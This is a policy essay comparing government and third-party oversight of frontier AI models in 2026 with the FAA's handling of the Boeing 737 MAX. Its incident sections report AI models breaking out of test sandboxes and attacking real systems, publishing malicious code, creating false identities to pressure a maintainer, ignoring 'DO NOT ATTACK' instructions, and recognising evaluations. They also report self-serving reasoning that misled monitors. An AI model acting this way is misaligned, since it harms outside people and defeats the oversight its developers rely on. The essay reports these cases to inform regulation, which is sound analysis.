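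In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Associated Press reported in November that publication had stopped, but CAISI still published some of its work. Its news list at NIST includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, a later item about that model's successor, released in August, and joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The lack of published findings seems to matter most for American models, which are the ones an American regulator would have to judge.

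AISI has more money and a longer public record of testing, but it too relies on developers' consent. In September it did not get early access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies to hold the models back from foreign testers until American officials had examined them. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

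The loss was not permanent, since AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But no British law entitled it to the models it missed. European aviation authorities also rely heavily on the FAA's work when they approve American aircraft, but unlike AISI, they can refuse approval if they don't get the evidence they want, which keeps the aircraft out of service.

### Assessors inside the companies

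In late 2026, outside testers got their deepest access from the developers themselves. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why testers wanted to work inside the companies. Until recently, outsiders often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

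#### METR at Anthropic

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. The company compares them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. METR publishes its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate the company but have less access.

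Under this arrangement, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in November and concluded that it had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. A company that underestimates this pace will prepare its safeguards too late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and says that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

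Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, say that there were redactions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

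Aircraft manufacturers also keep their safety analyses confidential, and the public did not see Boeing's analysis of MCAS before the crashes. But the FAA was entitled to see it and could have refused to certify the aircraft on the basis of it. The redactions in METR's report would matter less if a regulator could read the full version and act on it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued two months earlier that METR could not restrain the company. METR discloses that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thought there were too few of them for the job. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has. The November review weakens the concern about social ties, since METR publicly contradicted Anthropic, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement and METR could do nothing except say so.

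#### Four assessors at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI announced narrower pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors work on site within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's controls, both in tests and when OpenAI's staff use them. They are also studying whether such attempts would show up in the models' written reasoning. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment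 Pilot with OpenAI*.

Altman promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

Embedded assessors from METR and Apollo Research work for outside organizations and can publish criticism, but they have no authority to approve a model. Boeing's delegated staff could approve the company's work, but they answered to managers who wanted it approved. A regulator could combine independence with authority by requiring embedded assessors to report to it, as bank examiners do. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in that position.

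### Models that recognise a test

Even an examiner with full access can have trouble interpreting the results, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, in 96 percent of cases.

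That figure comes from one test, and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. But Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. An examiner who sees good behaviour may therefore be seeing a safe model, or one that behaves well when it thinks someone is checking. More tests of the same kind don't help, because they give no evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

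An airframe responds to a load the same way whether or not it is being tested. When engineers bend a wing in a test rig until it breaks, the result applies to flight if the rig reproduces flight loads.

Aviation has a version of the problem with people, since test pilots, unlike airline crews, know which malfunction is coming. Volkswagen's engineers created a version in cars by writing software that recognised an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly until the test ended. An investigator who found that code could show what it was for. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, as part of a general ability to work out what situation it is in, so there may be no such code to find.

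Examiners can make their tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use. They can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the situation as a test, although that reasoning may omit things that affect its behaviour. They can also study the model as the developer uses it internally, as Apollo Research is doing at OpenAI, and this is a strong argument for giving examiners such access. But more realistic tests can be riskier. In July a model that AISI was testing with a live internet connection submitted malicious code to a real software project.

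### Do regulators still lack the ability to test AI?

Governments face several problems in testing frontier models, and these have different remedies. Sceptics of an approval gate often reduce them to a lack of capability, which was a fair summary a few years ago but no longer is.

| Body | How it gets access | Published standard for passing | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, for aircraft | The applicant must allow any test the FAA needs | Yes, mainly Part 25 | Yes, before and after release |
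| NSA and other agencies under Order 14409 | The developer volunteers | No, the benchmark is classified | No |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | No | No |
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | No | No |
| European Commission | Legal right to demand it | No, developers set their own risk criteria | Yes, but without prior approval |
| Embedded assessors | Contract with the developer | No | No |

Lack of skill is no longer the main obstacle to outside testing. AISI can run demanding tests on unreleased models, CAISI is writing methods for others to use, and METR found a weakness in a leading developer's own assessment. Skilled people are still scarce, and CAISI could not examine every important model on its present budget. Evaluation awareness limits what developers' own staff can learn as well as what outsiders can, so it is a weakness of the science more than of governments.

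Outside testers have more access than they used to, but they could easily lose it. American and British testers have seen many models before release, and METR has seen far more of Anthropic's internal work than any outsider had before. But outside Europe, nearly all of this access depends on the developer's goodwill, and AISI's experience in September shows how quickly a third party can interrupt it.

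The biggest gap is that no tester in the table has a public rule it can use to show that a model has failed. More money would help CAISI's staff develop such a rule, but money alone would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

European regulators have the power to refuse a model, and the Commerce Department improvised something close to it in June. Congress could create a proper version fairly quickly, through a bill such as the MONITOR Act or the draft SAFE AI Act. If it did so before anyone had written the criteria for refusal, developers would face decisions much like the one about Fable 5. They would have a right to appeal, but little to base an appeal on.

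## Can the harms be counted and traced to a model?

Aviation regulators wrote many of their rules after crashes revealed what earlier rules had missed. An AI regulator could build up criteria for refusing a model in the same way if it could count the harms that models cause and find out why they happened. Some AI harms leave a more complete record than a crash does, but others may never appear as an event that anyone could investigate.

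### Why an air crash is good evidence

A crash happens at a known time and place and is easy to distinguish from normal operation. Airlines also know how many flights they operate, so it is possible to calculate a crash rate. Two months after the second MAX crash, the FAA (2019) told a House committee that one airline passenger had died in more than 90 million US flights over ten years.

Airliners carry two recorders built to survive a crash, one for data from the instruments and controls and one for cockpit sound. Investigators know from the recorded data how often MCAS pushed the Lion Air aircraft's nose down and how often the pilots countered it.

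Accident investigators are independent of the regulator. The NTSB has been separate from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. It cannot write rules or fine anyone, but it can criticise the FAA in public. Under international rules, investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads them. Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities therefore led the investigations of the two MAX crashes, and neither answered to Boeing or the FAA.

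### The FAA's forecast of 15 more crashes

In December 2018, about a month after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff forecast that the MAX fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life if Boeing left MCAS as it was, or about one every three years. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and last about 45 years, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

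The forecast was probably much too low. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 45 years, they would complete 216,000 aircraft-years, so the forecast amounts to one fatal accident per 14,000 aircraft-years. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAX aircraft in early 2019, so the fleet completed at most about 145 aircraft-years between the two crashes. At the forecast's average rate, the chance of another fatal accident in that time was about 1 percent, or about 2 percent if each aircraft flew for only half of the 45 years.

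*FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (ProgramBusiness) reports that the MAX had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights by the time regulators grounded it, a figure that industry officials based on unofficial data. Two accidents are too few to fix a rate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of an accident to seven accidents per million flights. But even the low end is more than 20 times the rate for US airlines in the FAA's testimony. Because the number of flights was known, two crashes were enough to show that something was badly wrong.

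The FAA did not ground the fleet after making its forecast. It had already issued its emergency directive to pilots, and Boeing had agreed to tell crews worldwide how to respond to the fault. An FAA representative later said an unsafe condition had been clear "from the beginning", but added that such analyses often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. Neither the agency nor Boeing published the forecast. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure released it a year later, FlightGlobal reported. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a forecast and asked why the FAA had let the MAX keep flying.

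The FAA completed a second risk analysis on March 12, 2019, two days after the Ethiopian crash, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. The FAA grounded the MAX the next day. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the agency's method and made 13 recommendations, but the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 forecast with the panel, The Columbian reported.

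After the first crash, FAA staff knew the cause and had forecast more crashes, yet the agency still relied on pilots to counter MCAS instead of grounding the plane. Boeing had relied on pilots in the same way when it designed the system. An AI regulator with equally good data could make the same mistake unless it had decided in advance how much risk would lead it to withdraw a model.

### AI harms that are hard to count

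AI harms are hard to count for different reasons. A harm may be spread thinly over many people, a person may have used the model to cause it, or it may be a disaster that has never happened.

#### Harm spread over many people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. The fault is documented, but there was no single event to investigate. Some people may have acted on bad ideas that the model praised, but they might have done so without the praise. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the risks of frontier models can affect many people in complex ways that are hard to predict. They use healthcare to illustrate how hard it is to assign liability when AI contributes to a human decision.

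Statistics can reveal harms that no individual case would prove, but detecting a small effect takes an enormous study. Suppose 1 percent of people develop a certain mental health problem each year, and using a chatbot raises that to 1.01 percent. Among a billion users, the chatbot would cause 100,000 extra cases a year. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 16 million users and 16 million non-users. They would also have to rule out other differences between the groups as the cause, since lonely people might be more likely both to use chatbots and to become ill.

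A developer could do better by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model and comparing the results, but it would mostly see what people typed, not what happened to them afterwards.

#### Misuse by a person

A crime committed with a model is often a definite event, but the person who used the model is its immediate cause. According to Smith (2025) in Fortune, Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud, influence campaigns and biological misuse.

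Anthropic could connect these operations to its models because the people involved were using Claude. But its reports are a poor measure of how much harm the models cause, because they cover only the attempts the company noticed. A rise in reported attempts could mean more misuse or better detection. Investigators would also need to know what the attackers could have done without the model, since a model contributes less by saving a skilled hacker an afternoon than by letting a beginner attack a bank.

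The law does not always require harms to be counted and traced exactly. Kierans and colleagues point out that the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate. They want AI companies to remain responsible for harm from their systems even when someone else misuses those systems. An investigator would then have to determine whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, which is easier than dividing the blame between the developer and the person who misused the system.

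#### Disasters that have never happened

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so regulators have no past cases from which to estimate the risk. This is an extreme form of the small-sample problem that Carpenter and Ezell raise.

A short clean record is weak evidence. The formula for failure-free flight hours also works for years. No such catastrophe has happened in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. With 95 percent confidence, that rules out only an average rate above about three every four years. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the models of 2026 can do much more than those of 2022.

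Aviation investigators learn about rare dangers from near misses as well as crashes. AI developers and government testers had several near misses in 2026 and reconstructed them in detail.

### Tracing the incidents of 2026

The break-ins that Anthropic found in its records happened during cybersecurity exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) disclosed the first three. Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, in a longer assessment.

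In each exercise, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models then broke into real systems. In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

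Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, which was to investigate independently. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A complete record can still mislead the people or programs that read it. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was simulated. After further study, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their own accounts. Anthropic also tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning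 after the fact. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

#### AISI's own incident

On July 28, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to find out how much the models could do. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report*.

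AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. Across ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted other affected parties.

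AISI counted runs, the equivalent of flights. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in one of 35. These rates apply only to that exercise. Some runs wrongly led the model to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Some models also found and reused accounts that an earlier model had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

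#### Replaying the decision

After a crash, engineers can reproduce the failures for a crew in a simulator, but they cannot put the same pilots back in the cockpit with no memory of what happened. AISI's researchers did something close to that with Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, and used another program to imitate the internet so that the model could not affect anyone.

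During long tasks, software periodically summarizes a model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

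This result makes a simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. The researchers suspect that training made the model pursue its tasks too persistently, but they lacked the training information needed to check. Anthropic had that information but found no single root cause.

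Replays can also show whether an outcome was typical. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. An investigator with only the original record might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and each of the other six in 8 percent or fewer. The later Anthropic models almost never did so, but they were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much safer they were. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the responses from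 its tools were fabricated.

Investigators could therefore trace these harms to a particular model and even a particular decision, but they could not trace the decision to its origin in training. The MAX investigators got further. They could trace the false sensor reading to the software, and the software to Boeing's assumption about pilots, which gave regulators something specific to correct.

#### Who investigated

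AISI and Anthropic each investigated their own incidents first. They also worked together on AISI's incidents, and published separate findings on October 23. Anthropic released the full transcript of its most serious case. METR will review both sets of incidents, and its agreement with Anthropic lets it question employees and read transcripts from outside the period in question. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension.

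The law gives crash investigators their powers, so they do not need the manufacturer's consent. Outside reviewers of AI have sometimes had much less independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR's later terms rule out a veto. But a company that can set the terms of an investigation can set more restrictive ones after a more embarrassing incident.

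### Who has to report an incident

An American airline must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident. It must also report certain incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as the failure of a flight control system. A manufacturer generally has 24 hours to tell the FAA about specified kinds of failure or defect. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the FAA will usually not penalise an unintentional violation that they report promptly.

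The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union also require incident reports, some with similarly short deadlines. They differ from aviation's rules more in what companies must report. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Anthropic's four incidents probably fell outside it, because nobody has reported any injuries and the company found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. In aviation, reports of near misses like these are among the most useful, because investigators can learn from them before anyone dies.

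Freedman and Hadfield argue that if OpenAI or Anthropic had not disclosed its models' break-ins, no independent institution would have discovered them. That may be an overstatement, because Hugging Face's security staff had noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models. Still, a victim who detects an intrusion may not be able to tell that an AI model was responsible.

Outsiders keep their own lists of incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page, for example, includes the AISI incident. Such lists help researchers find similar cases, but they include only incidents that someone has made public, and researchers cannot use them to work out how often models do the same thing without incident. Developers have much of the missing information, such as how many tasks their agents carried out. A reporting law could require developers to include this information in each incident report, so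 that regulators could calculate incident rates and compare companies.

### Grounding a fleet and withdrawing a model

When the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, airlines had to park the planes and find replacements. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every customer much faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. It can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did after the flattering update to GPT-4o.

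Being able to stop a model quickly helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and Anthropic did not discover its incidents for months. Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the models had left there. As more businesses depend on a model, a regulator may hesitate to withdraw it, much as the FAA hesitated to ground the MAX.

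Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies can sit on thousands of private computers, and no developer or regulator can recall them all. By contrast, an airline could hardly fly a grounded airliner in secret, because the aircraft is large, has a registration number and needs an airport. The model's developer also has no record of what people do with the copies, so an investigator may be unable to establish that the model played a part in a crime.

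Developers therefore have to build protection into a model before they publish it, and other people may be able to remove it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an October 2026 study of openly available models that work with proteins. The study found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training by someone else could weaken it.

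## Which lessons of the 737 MAX carry over to AI and which mislead

Investigators could recommend specific changes because they could trace the two MAX crashes to specific decisions. In a report, staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) made more than 70 findings under five themes: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But both parties supported the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the law that followed in December 2020.

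Each lesson in these documents depends on something that was true of Boeing, the FAA or aircraft in general. The lesson carries over if the same is true of AI. Otherwise, Congress might copy a remedy for a problem that AI companies don't have.

### Redo the safety analysis when the design changes

Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and kept the analysis it had written for the weaker version. The 2020 Act told the FAA to tighten its rules for modified aircraft. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by its Democratic staff, says a manufacturer proposing a variant of an existing design should have to analyse the aircraft's systems together. The analysis should cover the combined effect of all the changes and what pilots and mechanics will need to learn.

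This lesson applies only if a written analysis exists and somebody can tell when a change has made it wrong. AI developers already write risk reports. Telling when one is out of date is harder, because a round of training can unintentionally alter a model's behaviour. But many of the assumptions behind a developer's decision are about the model's surroundings, which engineers can check. A developer may assume, for example, that a test environment has no route to the internet or that a filter reads every answer. Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems in tests where the environment did have a route to the internet. Developers could list such assumptions and check each one automatically without a scientific breakthrough.

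Boeing's engineers considered whether the more powerful MCAS needed a new analysis and wrongly decided it did not. An AI developer should therefore not leave that decision entirely to the team making the change. With that addition, the lesson carries over well, although the developer will have to repeat more of its tests than an aircraft manufacturer would.

### Test what people will actually do

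The weakest part of Boeing's analysis was an assumption about human factors, the study of how people work with machines: that pilots would react within four seconds. The 2020 Act required the FAA to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety management, which reported in February 2024. The panel thought that Boeing's human factors specialists had set the industry's standard when they helped design the 757 and 767 (FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*). Boeing later eroded their influence by reorganising, cutting staff, scattering its experts and moving its headquarters. When the panel visited, the company was trying to reverse this decline.

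Engineers can test an assumption about pilots because pilots are trained professionals who face a limited set of emergencies, most of which a simulator can reproduce. The people who deal with AI models vary much more than pilots do.

A developer's staff are the closest equivalent to pilots. After a model at OpenAI got past its network restrictions in September, staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. Any safety argument that relied on staff to stop a model within minutes would have been as wrong as Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react. A surprise drill could have exposed the slow response beforehand, and an outside examiner could watch such a drill.

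Ordinary users are harder to test than pilots because they have no common training and use a model for almost anything. Developers can still run trials with samples of users, which cost far less than flight tests, but the results may not apply to another product or group of people. Attackers, unlike pilots and ordinary users, are looking for a way around the safeguards, so measuring their average reaction time isn't useful. A developer has to pay skilled people to attack the system and assume that others will eventually do better.

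### Have someone review the whole system

The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but its certification engineers did not. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, told the Senate committee's staff that Boeing had taken a "slice and dice" approach to certifying the aircraft.

Joe Jacobsen, then an FAA specialist in how airliners handle, would have been responsible for the technical content of an issue paper on MCAS. He told a Senate committee that he first heard of the system on November 6, 2018, a week after the Lion Air crash. When he saw data from the flight recorder the next day, it was immediately obvious to him that the design had a serious flaw. He believes at least six experienced FAA engineers in Seattle would have rejected MCAS at once if they had known about it.

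Jacobsen judged the design after it had killed people, and he has since volunteered on behalf of victims' families. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a similar, more cautious conclusion. A qualified person who saw the whole of MCAS could plausibly have recognised the danger.

Nobody can find a flaw in a model's weights by looking at them, but several of the AI incidents of 2026 came from a poor fit between parts that people can inspect. A reviewer responsible for both the instructions and the network in Anthropic's exercises could have noticed that they did not match. The lesson therefore applies well inside a developer's own systems, and embedded assessors are starting to get the access they would need to act on it. It applies less well after release, when thousands of customers have connected the model to software that no single reviewer will see.

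### Tell the regulator and users about critical functions

Boeing hid the importance of MCAS from the FAA and left it out of the pilots' manual. The 2020 Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.

Boeing could have provided all this because its engineers had written MCAS and knew what it was for. An AI developer may not know that a model has a dangerous ability. Even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for weapons-related abilities. A duty to disclose known dangers would give a company some reason not to look too hard for them, so an AI law should also make developers disclose which dangers they tested for and how thoroughly.

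Telling pilots about MCAS would not have endangered anyone, but publishing a list of the requests that a model's filters fail to catch would help attackers. AI developers therefore have a better reason for secrecy than Boeing had, though they can use the same reason to hide embarrassing results. The obvious answer is for developers to tell an examiner everything and tell users only what they need to use the product safely. But disclosure is a less complete remedy for AI than for aircraft, because no American examiner yet has the FAA's power to act on what a company discloses.

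### Shield reviewers from schedule pressure

The Senate committee's report relies on seven named whistleblowers from Boeing, GE and the FAA. Boeing production staff faced "relentless" schedule pressure on the 737 MAX. Richard Kucera, a GE Aviation engineer, said he had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

Government engineers had trouble being heard too. Before the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 over its overheating batteries, one of the agency's engineers warned managers that the lack of a fireproof enclosure could lead to a catastrophic fire. The FAA later required a steel box that vented outside the aircraft, which a former colleague said the engineer had originally proposed.

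These witnesses came forward because they had complaints, so their accounts cannot establish how common such pressure was. The 2024 panel had broader evidence, including more than 250 interviews, seven staff surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents.

By then Boeing had separated the management of its delegated staff from the design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish people through pay or layoff rankings. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Employees doubted that Boeing's internal reporting system was anonymous, and a manager could end up investigating a complaint about their own department. The panel asked for measurements of whether the reforms to the delegated unit were working, but Boeing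 provided none. Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

AI developers are under at least as much commercial pressure as Boeing was. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. But Boeing's delegated staff had legal authority to withhold approval, and the reforms were meant to let them use it. Safety staff at an AI company have only the authority its leaders give them. Shielding them from this pressure could have the same effect only if Congress or the companies first gave particular reviewers the power to stop a model.

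#### What whistleblower laws cover

The 2020 Act extended federal whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Covering lawful conduct matters because Boeing and the FAA mostly followed the rules when they certified the MAX.

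The narrow definition is a weakness. Ed Pierson, one of the Senate's seven whistleblowers, was a senior manager at Boeing who had warned of chaos in its manufacturing. A comparable manager at an AI company, such as one who runs its data centres, might fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that person for reporting a suspected violation of the law, but might not protect them for reporting a danger that broke no law.

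SB 53 addresses one fault that the panel found at Boeing, where employees who reported a problem often never learned the outcome. The law requires the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it a monthly update. Staff may still not trust the channel. Boeing's had existed for about five years when the panel reported, and many employees still preferred to tell their manager.

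#### Anthropic's delays

The best evidence that an AI company can resist schedule pressure comes from Anthropic. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

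Some news reports described this as a six-week release delay. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, and it limited employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's account of both decisions but presents the six weeks as a release delay.

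The company has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This may matter more than the six-week delay itself, because the extra time achieves little without people to use it.

It is uncertain how much the delay slows the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates a median effect of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the effect. But Anthropic's main reason for waiting was to secure the weights before training a more dangerous model,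 and the delay can achieve that even if it barely slows AI in general.

It is also unclear how much the delay harms Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage, though one morning's trading cannot establish that they reward caution.

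Boeing's leaders never made a comparable decision about the MAX, so Anthropic's delay is evidence that a developer can put safety work ahead of its schedule without an accident forcing it to. But Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay, while the engineers who worried about MCAS were far more junior. A delay chosen by the company's leaders is poor evidence that a junior reviewer there could impose one. Anthropic also set the standard it must meet in January and can decide for itself whether it has met it.

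Competition limits what one company will do alone. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Amodei does not treat voluntary restraint as sufficient. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei's essay calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as commercial release, when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

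### Taking authority back from the company

In the 2020 Act, Congress let the FAA keep delegating to Boeing but made it approve each member of Boeing's unit and assign its own advisers to them. This stopped short of what many people see as the obvious lesson of the MAX, that the FAA should take back the power it gave to Boeing.

The FAA completely took back Boeing's power to issue, on the FAA's behalf, the airworthiness certificate that each aircraft needs at the end of production. The dates below come from FAA (2025), FAA (2026) and Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

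| Date | What the FAA did | Aircraft affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Began issuing every airworthiness certificate itself | 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Did the same because of production faults | 787 |
| After January 2024 | Capped production, at first at 38 aircraft a month | 737 MAX |
| September 29, 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks | Some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |
| July 20, 2026 | Let Boeing issue certificates every week | All 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

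In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had removed four bolts that held the panel in place and not put them back. The aircraft was almost new, and since 2019 the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for every MAX itself instead of letting Boeing do it. That change did not prevent the fault, partly because the interior wall hid the missing bolts by the time anyone inspected the finished aircraft.

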